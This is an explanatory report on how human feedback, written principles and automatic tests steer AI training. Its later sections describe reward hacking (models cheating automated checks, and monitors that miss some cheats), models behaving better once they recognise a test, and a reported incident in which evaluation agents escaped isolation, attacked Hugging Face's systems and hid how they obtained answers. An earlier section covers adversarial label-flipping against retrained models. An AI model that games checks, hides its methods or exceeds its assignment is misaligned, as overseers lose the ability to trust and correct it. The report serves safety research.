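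A penalty for moving away from the previous model does not provide such a floor, because the allowed changes add up from one model to the next and the original answers still disappear. Developers would have to measure the distance from a fixed model or dataset.

Human selection thus steers the model at the start, since users who preferred B would have produced a model that answers B. After ten generations, different feedback might change nothing. The model's answers still reflect people's original preference, but selection has removed the means of correcting it. This matters most for judgements people are likely to revise, such as which medical advice is sound or which jokes are acceptable.

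### When some of the picks are hostile

So far all users have wanted the same thing. In Wei and Zhang (2025), *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a company pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model will disappoint its real users. If a share φ of picks follows a hostile reward h and the rest follows the real users' reward r, then with large K the average of e^r changes by

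(1 − φ) × variance of e^r / average of e^r + φ × covariance of e^r and e^h / average of e^h

If the hostile users tend to like what the real users like, the covariance is positive and the loop still moves towards what the real users want. Careless or eccentric users therefore do little lasting harm. If the covariance is negative, the two terms have opposite signs and the loop is no longer guaranteed to move that way.

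In the two-answer example, a hostile group can prefer B as strongly as everyone else prefers A, but once B is rare it still shrinks in every generation unless that group makes more than 27% of the picks, so the loop is fairly robust to crude opposition.

Wei and Zhang's attacks are more effective because an algorithm selects which preference labels to flip. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the simulated users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with rewards from 10 down to 1. A reward model trained on pairs of images then selected 25,000 of every 50,000 generated images for retraining. Flipping a random 20% of the preference labels weakened the effect of selection and made it erratic. When the algorithm chose which 20% to flip, the generator ended up producing mostly the three classes that users liked least.

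A single round of attack appears to do little harm compared with repeated rounds. After the first round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various targeted attacks. An even spread over the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks had roughly cancelled one round of selection. Image quality did not fall noticeably, so an ordinary quality check would again have missed the attacks.

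Real data was only a partial defence here. It pulled the class proportions back towards those of the original images, which keeps a later correction possible, but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang also consider removing unusual picks, but warn that this could discard the real preferences of minority groups. A platform that has only the picks may be unable to tell a saboteur from a person with uncommon taste.

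### Several preferences at once

Honest users also disagree, and their disagreement can protect variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which a share q of the picks follows one group's reward and the rest follow another's. They prove that if the two groups' favourites are different enough, and nothing else appeals to both, the models settle into a mixture of the two. The first group's favourites get a share close to q, which approaches q as the preferences become more strongly opposed.

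The two-answer case has an exact solution for large K. If a share q of picks comes from people who prefer A by a reward gap of d, and the rest comes from people who prefer B by the same gap, A's long-run share is

(q × (e^d + 1) − 1) / (e^d − 1)

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. With d = 1, a 60% majority ends up with 72% of the output, and a minority of 27% or less ends up with nothing. With d = 3, the 60% majority gets 61%, and only minorities below about 5% disappear. Mild preferences are therefore the ones at risk. People who like B only slightly more than A will often pick A when the model offers mostly A, and so help to remove the answer they prefer.

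Falahati and colleagues describe the outcome as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In this standard model of negotiation, the fair agreement is the one that maximises the product of what each side gains over having no agreement, with each gain raised to the power of that side's bargaining weight. Here, no agreement means that the other group's favourites take over completely. If a share α of the output goes to the first group's favourites, the gains are proportional to α and 1 − α, and the product to be maximised is

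α^q × (1 − α)^(1−q)

which peaks at α = q.

This is a limited fairness property, because the bargaining covers only mixtures of the two groups' favourites. A compromise that both groups like fairly well would often serve them better. When the groups are strongly opposed and K is large, such a compromise can spread only if each group would choose it over its own favourite more than one time in three (assuming both groups feel the same about it). Otherwise the model alternates between two answers that each displease half its users.

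The experiments support the general idea better than the exact shares. Falahati and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 set-up with rewards for different classes and measured the entropy of the class proportions. This entropy is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.3 if the ten classes are equally common. It was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences and 1.69 with five. But when one of two preferences determined only 30% of the picks, entropy was 0.04. A stable 70–30 split between two classes would have given 0.61, so the minority's class had almost disappeared.

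One possible reason is that people can only pick from what they see. If the majority never picks the minority's favourite, then once that favourite is rare, its share is multiplied each generation by at most the number of samples shown times the minority's share of the picks. A 30% minority can keep its favourite from disappearing when people choose from four samples, since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1, but not when they choose from two. On a service that offers four images, a group that makes under a quarter of the picks will therefore lose its favourite if the majority never picks it, however strongly the group prefers it.

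Falahati and colleagues also tested the idea on text with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They retrained it with two preferences for the number of words in an answer. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the lengths of its answers remained.

### Owners and the public

Developers also select, by filtering the data before training, while users choose what to share after a model's release. The two groups may want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model's owner picks from its output, a new model trains on those picks, and the public then picks from the new model's output. The public's picks join the data for later rounds.

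Their results depend on how far the two sides agree:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast.
- If some favourites are shared, only those survive.
- If none are shared, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preference merely decides which of them.

The last result would count against the view that public selection keeps steering models, because it would mean that the public can choose only within limits that developers set.

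A direct calculation gives a different answer. Suppose both sides really do select in every round, with large K. The owner's selection multiplies each probability by e^(r_owner), and the public's by e^(r_public), so a full round multiplies it by

e^(r_owner + r_public)

before rescaling. The output with the highest sum wins. The order of selection, which the University of Waterloo thesis *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* also presents as critical, makes no difference, because the order of multiplication doesn't.

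For example, take three answers with these rewards:

| Answer | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

According to the theorem for conflicting preferences, A should win. Under joint selection, C wins instead, although it is neither side's favourite, and after ten generations A trails it by a factor of about three million. When both sides share a favourite, the result matches what Falahati and colleagues describe, because an answer that is best for both sides also has the highest sum.

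The owner's priority comes from an assumption about retraining, not from acting first. The paper sets the next model equal to the distribution the owner selected. The public's picks enter the dataset, but the owner's next pool of samples still follows the model's own distribution, so those picks never affect the model. Taken literally, this assumption gives the public no influence, not even over which of the owner's favourites survive.

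The experiments don't settle the matter. In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner and the public each preferred points inside a circle, and the two circles did not overlap. Falahati and colleagues report that the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle nearest the public's. With the rewards they used, the nearest point of the owner's circle also ties for the highest combined reward, so this result fits either rule quite well. In a test with GPT-2, the public preferred answers of five or six words, and the model settled at about four. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. If the first is right, the model ended up outside the owner's range, which looks more like a compromise than a win for the owner.

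Owners do have more power than the public in practice, but the calculation suggests that this comes more specifically from deciding whether public picks enter training at all and from being able to select more intensively. If the owner in the example filtered five times for every public pick, A would score 5 × 2 + 0 = 10 and C would score 5 × 1.5 + 2 = 9.5, so the owner would get its favourite. People who want the public to keep some influence should therefore ask how much of the selection the public does and whether anyone can check that its picks are used.

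*The Alignment Game* also contains an impossibility theorem. When the owner and the public have different favourites, it rules out having all three of the following:

- Coverage, meaning that favourites of each side that the other does not share stay in the output.
- Symmetry, meaning that swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged.
- Independence from the starting point, meaning that every original model that can produce all the outputs leads to the same result.

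Joint selection illustrates the conflict. It treats the two sides alike, and if only one answer has the highest sum, it reaches the same result from any starting point. However, it keeps only one answer.

Falahati and colleagues say the theorem covers every recursive mechanism based on Bradley-Terry selection, which seems too broad. Their later scheme, in which each pick follows one of two preferences at random, is a counterexample when there are two possible answers, A and B. If each side makes half the picks and the two preferences are equally strong, the model settles at 50% A and 50% B, so both answers survive. Swapping the sides changes nothing, and every starting mix that contains both answers leads to the same result. The conflict arises when every sample has to satisfy both sides. Developers who want to preserve disagreement can let different people choose different samples instead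 of combining everyone's wishes into one score.

### From small image models to language models

Classifiers and simple formulas made the selections in these experiments, so the experiments test how repeated selection changes a model but not how people would select. Real users tire, copy one another and share things because they are shocking. The theory also holds preferences fixed, whereas *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them shift with the model. Finally, the theory covers only one model at a time. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines models that also train on each other's output, and this cross-training can weaken or even reverse the effect of human selection.

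Exact retraining is a strong assumption for a language model. It leaves out the sampling errors and limited capacity that cause collapse without selection, so real loops could lose rare answers sooner than the formulas predict. Generalisation has the opposite effect, because a language model that never sees answer B in its latest training data may still produce it from related facts and arguments it learned elsewhere. The 64% figure is the chance that a sample misses B, and a large model would probably take longer to lose B for good.

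The closed loop also describes pretraining poorly, because human-written pages still supply a great deal of reference data. Chatbot output that people share is a small part of the pretraining data, so selection on the web will steer the next model only weakly.

Fine-tuning is closer to the theory. When developers keep the best of several generated answers, as NVIDIA did for its conversational data, their own judge makes the selection instead of the public. Strong preference training has the same effect as many generations of selection, so the losses can occur within a single product cycle. Keeping a small set of varied human answers in every round would be an inexpensive safeguard, though developers would have to update the set as people's views change.

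## The view that people now steer through written rules and automatic tests

NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to turn Nemotron-4 340B, a language model it released in 2024, into an assistant. Half were for supervised fine-tuning and half were ratings of answers. Models generated more than 98% of the data for this stage. NVIDIA trained a reward model on the human ratings and used it to rank much of the generated data, so a small number of ratings had a large influence.

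On the third view, developers can use more synthetic training data without losing control, because people who used to label answers one at a time now choose the tasks and write the principles, rubrics and tests that produce the labels.

Some recent recipes collect preference data without any judge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed the open recipe for OLMo 3, a 2025 model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from delta learning, which marks a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's without anyone comparing the two. The only human judgement here is the general one that the stronger model's answers are usually better.

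Published recipes may understate how much human labelling developers use. Lambert writes that model-generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to publish it. People also still create the benchmarks and the correct answers that developers use to evaluate models.

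### Training against written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced training with written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They began with a model that would answer harmful requests. The model answered such a request, criticised its answer using one of 16 principles, and rewrote the answer. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. They then trained that model further with AI feedback based on similar principles.

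The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by a model using the principles and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. The method that gave rise to this view therefore still relied heavily on human labels.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says that it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data. This data includes material that helps a model understand the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The text can therefore influence what a model reads, what it imitates and what training rewards. But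 an existing model interprets the text to produce this data, and a long explanation leaves more room for interpretation than a short rule.

OpenAI tried a narrower version in which people break a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it lectures the user". A model checks each statement, and the results add to or subtract from the reward. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports safety comparable to training with human feedback, fewer refusals of harmless requests, and much less need for human data. The news site The Decoder points out that the method needs clear rules, which don't exist for tasks such as writing a good essay, although developers can combine it with human feedback for those tasks.

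The effect of changing a principle depends on how far the change moves the judge model's choices. Suppose again that the starting model gives two answers equally often, the judge prefers A in 73% of comparisons, and training with β at 0.1 makes the model give A almost every time. Someone then rewrites the principle to favour B, but the judge still prefers A in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap falls from 1 to about 0.4, yet the trained model still gives A 98.3% of the time. If the new wording had lowered the judge's preference for A to 40%, the trained model would have given A only 1.7% of the time.

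Strong optimisation therefore makes the effect of written rules all-or-nothing. An edit that changes many of the judge's decisions can leave the finished model's behaviour almost visibly unchanged, while a slightly stronger edit can reverse it. Developers who only check that the judge responds to a new rule could easily be wrong about how the rule will affect the finished model.

### Training against automatic tests

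With a verifiable reward, people choose problems and write a check, and a program scores every attempt. A widely used algorithm for learning from these scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

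advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is to multiply 17 by 24, and two of eight attempts end in 408. Those two receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the probabilities can move in one step. An attempt that reached 408 through two errors that cancelled gets the same credit as a sound one.

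If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time has a 90% chance of producing both successes and failures in eight attempts. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, the chance is only 8%. People therefore do much of their steering by choosing problems. To make a model better at something, they have to supply problems it can sometimes solve and keep replacing them as it improves.

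### Documents written to a specification

People can also decide what kind of text a model reads during pretraining and have other models write it. Tice and colleagues tested whether this affects how a model later behaves. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or seize power, from science fiction to safety research, and a model trained on it might learn that AI assistants behave this way.

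The researchers compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text and other standard material. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the unfiltered material plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. In one model's synthetic documents, the AI systems acted as their developers would want, and in the other's they did not.

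To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the system's own values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions, with about 5,600 documents for each situation. The textbook-based questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

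| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article-based questions | Misaligned choices, textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, almost all of which carried over to new situations. The effect of the filter suggests that novels and blog posts about dangerous machines made the model somewhat more likely to choose misaligned actions, although their writers weren't trying to train a model.

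All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The difference remained after more than two million training conversations, but most of those taught general skills such as following instructions. Only about 150,000 concerned safety, and they dealt mainly with dangerous or offensive requests, not deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which may be a harder test.

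After the later training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of the expected lasting effect. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. Whatever the reason, people can't assume that a change in the documents will still shift behaviour in the same direction at the end of training.

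The method adds fairly little to training. Adding the documents only during the last 1% of pretraining produced almost as much benefit as including them throughout. After later training, models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late addition and 13.2% with the documents included throughout. Average scores on ordinary capability tests fell by two to four percentage points. The larger concern is that choosing between two written options may not predict what a model does when it can act. The researchers could not test this because the models were too weak.

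### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will become a minor source of training. A model that imitates people cannot go far beyond what people already know, and developers have used up most of the best human text. An AI system that acts and observes the results produces new data that improve as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

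Silver and Sutton also argue that a human rater who scores a plan before anyone has carried it out is predicting its consequences. If the system finds a plan that is better than the rater realises, training on the rating discourages that plan. They therefore want rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a teaching system or carbon dioxide levels for one that works on the climate.

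They still give people an important role. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, a learned reward function would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the user's reports of satisfaction or distress would adjust the combination. People can also report results, such as how a cake tasted, instead of judging the recipe. If the system pursued a measurement too far, signs of human concern would change the reward before serious harm resulted.

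This proposal could meet the report's test of steering with very little feedback, since a few complaints could redirect millions of automatic scores. But it works as a safeguard only if people notice the harm in time and connect it with the system's actions. They could plausibly do so for poor sleep, but the correction could come too late for harm that takes years to appear or that the system has an incentive to hide. The proposal also creates an incentive to manipulate the reward function, because influencing a user's reported satisfaction may be easier than improving the user's health.

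### A check rewards what it can measure

The main objection to steering by rules and tests is that training rewards whatever passes the check, including behaviour the check's author never considered. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. An undetected cheat earns the same reward of 1 as an honest solution. With β at 0.1, that reward multiplies the odds of either one relative to a failed attempt by about 22,000.

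Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 8% of attempts, cheats successfully in 2% and fails in the rest. After training, it solves the task honestly 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, perhaps because its author made a mistake, the model still cheats in 2% of attempts at first. But no honest attempt can earn a reward, so after training it cheats in nearly every attempt.

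A monitor that reads the attempts and withholds the reward from cheats helps with the first task much more than with the second. Assume it recognises the kinds of cheating that make up nine tenths of the total and always misses the rest:

| | Before training | After training | After training with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions, possible task | 8% | 80% | 97.5% |
| Cheats, possible task | 2% | 20% | 2.4% |
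| Cheats, impossible task | 2% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

On the impossible task, the monitor barely reduces cheating and leaves only the kinds it can't detect. A real model, however, learns from many tasks at once, so honest behavior learned on one can carry over to another. Developers could reward the model for reporting that a task is impossible, but then it could also earn that reward by giving up on difficult tasks. To prevent that, someone has to know which tasks are impossible.

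*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with monitors and proposes a different use for them. When a monitor detects a cheat, the method confines what the model learns from the cheat to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In the experiments, this also prevented cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because the deleted parameters encoded cheating more generally. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to rely on the method for large models.

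An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far AI systems may go to satisfy a check. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the automatic scorer worked, not by a wish to steal the answers.

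Many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and these were usually the ones that started looking for a way to cheat. They soon found a way to produce the answers the scorer required, but they believed it would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents kept cheating, but their belief in the check led them to look for ways to disguise how they had got their answers and to study the scorer more closely. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

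This is strong evidence that agents can treat a score as the goal and the task as an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about how they came to do so, because the incident happened during an evaluation and METR did not investigate the training. METR also had only about 1,300 transcripts, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

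The rate of reward hacking varies widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. This range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. But the rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results on another set of tasks, which it describes as still in progress. On those tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

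### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

To address these problems, OpenAI wants people to examine a training run as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

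Several of the guidelines concern the reward directly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks with AI agents and by hand, and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test. It also wants developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to stop a training run if the rate passes a set limit. Automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, and people would lose one of their best ways to detect cheating. Other guidelines cover isolation, live monitoring and records that agents cannot alter.

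Checking the tasks seems the most useful of these measures. It could remove impossible tasks, where no penalty on detected cheating can make honesty score higher than cheating. Penalising cheating without other measures is riskier, for the reason Hu and colleagues give. Checking would not fix a test that works as its author intended but measures the wrong thing.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, which limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward.

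*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. The other three concern evaluations, conduct inside the company, and whether anyone would detect subversive reasoning. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have lasting access to a company's systems so that they can verify such claims. Outside verification matters because a developer that writes and approves its own safety case has an obvious interest in the result.

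OpenAI has since suggested common standards for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this. Until someone enforces the requirement, a safety case lets people steer a training run only to the extent that the company is willing to stop it, as OpenAI temporarily did with a run in 2026.

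### Changing the rule to see what happens

A developer can test whether a written rule steers a model by changing the rule, retraining with everything else the same, and measuring the difference in behaviour. The two versions of the rule should call for different conduct in situations the developer specifies in advance. Training a third model on a reworded rule with the same meaning would also help. If the rewording changes behaviour as much as the new rule does, the model is responding to the rule's wording rather than its intended meaning.

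Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came close to this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two models did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused.

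This supports the view that written principles steer AI systems, but the constitutions differed in many principles at once, so the experiment can't show which principle caused which change. To find out whether a particular sentence mattered, a company would have to change only that sentence.

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues is a cleaner comparison, because their models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. However, it tested documents rather than rules, and because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, the researchers did only one of each kind. The six-point rise from the documents about misaligned AI could therefore be partly chance, though the fall from 45% to 9% almost certainly isn't. For a large model, repeating only the last stages of training with one rule changed would take much less computing than starting again. The success of documents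 added late in training suggests that even this could reveal a good deal.

Such experiments are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models for capability, they reasoned more about the scenario, beyond the task itself. In peralice's tentative experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. A new rule against shortcuts could produce a drop as large as Fable 5.2's by teaching a model to behave well in tests, so developers would also need to measure the rule's effect on tasks that the model takes to be real.

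## Whether AI-made preference labels can stand in for human ones

When an AI judge applies written principles to label preferences, the model learns from the judge's choices. A small amount of human input can therefore keep control of the training only if the AI labels accurately reflect that input.

Researchers have mostly measured whether AI labels produce a model that scores well. This doesn't show that AI labels can stand in for human ones, because the AI judge's default preferences may be good enough to produce a high score even when the model doesn't do what people asked for.

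### What the same money buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data on a fixed budget. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

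To create the synthetic helpfulness data, a small Llama-based model played both the assistant and a user with a randomly drawn persona, and wrote two candidates for the assistant's last answer. Qwen-3-32B then compared the candidates 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote became the label. Each helpfulness example cost about one cent and each summary example about two cents, almost all of it for the judging. The researchers assumed that a human example cost $1.30, based on the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or nearly 100,000 synthetic helpfulness examples.

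Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the models levelled off or got worse. Olmo's helpful answers beat a reference answer 87.6% of the time at one budget but only 79.4% at $1,000. At that higher budget, 17.5% of its answers also broke off mid-sentence, up from 5.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that models soon have little left to learn from a single small generator and a single judge.

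Improving the models with human data cost far more than with synthetic data. Spending up to $1,000 on human data barely improved helpfulness. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Human data never caught up on summaries, where Llama reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples and took about 6,000 to recover.

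Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of the time with mixtures of human and synthetic data, less often than with either source alone. The researchers spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data for these mixtures, but even at 95%, the cheap synthetic examples for helpfulness outnumbered the human ones by about seven to one.

The synthetic examples seem to have been at least as useful one for one, not just cheaper, since about $200 buys as many synthetic summaries as $13,000 buys human ones. But they differed from the human examples in the text as well as the labels, so this doesn't show that an AI model chooses between two given answers as well as a person does. The human datasets also varied a great deal. One inferred preferences from Reddit votes, which reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness, and models trained on it did worse than untrained ones.

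An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, decided all these win rates. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten points or more. Agreement rates also don't show whether the judge's errors are random or biased. Random errors would make all the models look more alike, while a bias toward machine-written prose would favour the synthetic data.

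### Human labels that guide millions of others

Banerjee and colleagues simply pooled the data in their mixtures. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide the automatic ones in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all containing model-written text, and kept 26 million to train reward models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. People checked one set of pairs, AI models labelled another, and the researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels. They then tested it on the human-checked pairs. Wherever it was wrong or had low confidence, they found similar unchecked pairs and had several AI models label those by vote, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. A person's judgement on one pair could therefore affect the labels of similar pairs.

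The second stage involved no human labelling. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the public pairs. A pair passed only if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the first stage's best reward model or the AI judges.

People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, at most about 2% of the final data. The true share may be smaller, since the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over nine months comes to about 100,000.

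A preliminary run trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 290,000 preference pairs, 1.8% of an early pool of 16 million. The model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The pairs were curated rather than human-labelled, so the result shows the value of careful selection but not how many human labels a developer needs.

Liu and colleagues write that human effort "drives most performance gains". Their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, partly support this. In the first round, filtering by AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Over all eight rounds, the score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance and to 74.2 without it. When the researchers also reversed labels that looked wrong, instead of just discarding those pairs, the score reached 83.0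 with human guidance and 74.5 without it.

But annotators contributed little without help, improving the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. The largest gains came in the second stage, after the annotators had finished. The ablations therefore show that human-guided labelling beats unguided labelling, but not how much of the benefit comes from human judgement.

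The benchmark scores also don't show whose preferences the reward model learned. About three quarters of the pairs had a fairly objective answer, and a label that corrects a factual error improves a benchmark score whoever supplies it. The subjective pairs are better evidence for steering. AI models matched the human labels on 63% of these pairs when working alone, and on 84% when given human guidance and similar human-labelled examples. So human guidance and examples can move an AI judge towards people's choices, although the examples apparently came from the same human-labelled set as the test pairs.

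### Judges that favour their own kind

Without such guidance, AI judges share some preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how features such as flattery, padding and vagueness correlate with preferences. The average correlation was +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices.

A judge may also prefer its own answers. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers to one set of difficult questions ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Some of the higher ratings may be fair, since a strong model can write the best answer and recognise it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted outside rating of the answer from the judge's rating and counts only the difference as bias.

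A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favors its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by checking how often the judge picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference.

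Being told who wrote an answer can also bias an AI judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave judges a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when the source was hidden. When they added labels, judges raised their scores for anything marked as their own and lowered them for anything marked as another's, regardless of who had produced it. Developers can avoid this bias by removing the labels, but that does not stop judges from recognising writing style. The study hardly tested for this, because the judges were rating selections, which gave them little style to recognise.

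In training, a model can learn to produce whatever style earns a reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favour the style of the language model it was built from. It could then overrate answers from another model built from that same language model, whatever their quality. According to the paper, no simple correction works, because style is mixed up with content and its effect on the score varies from prompt to prompt.

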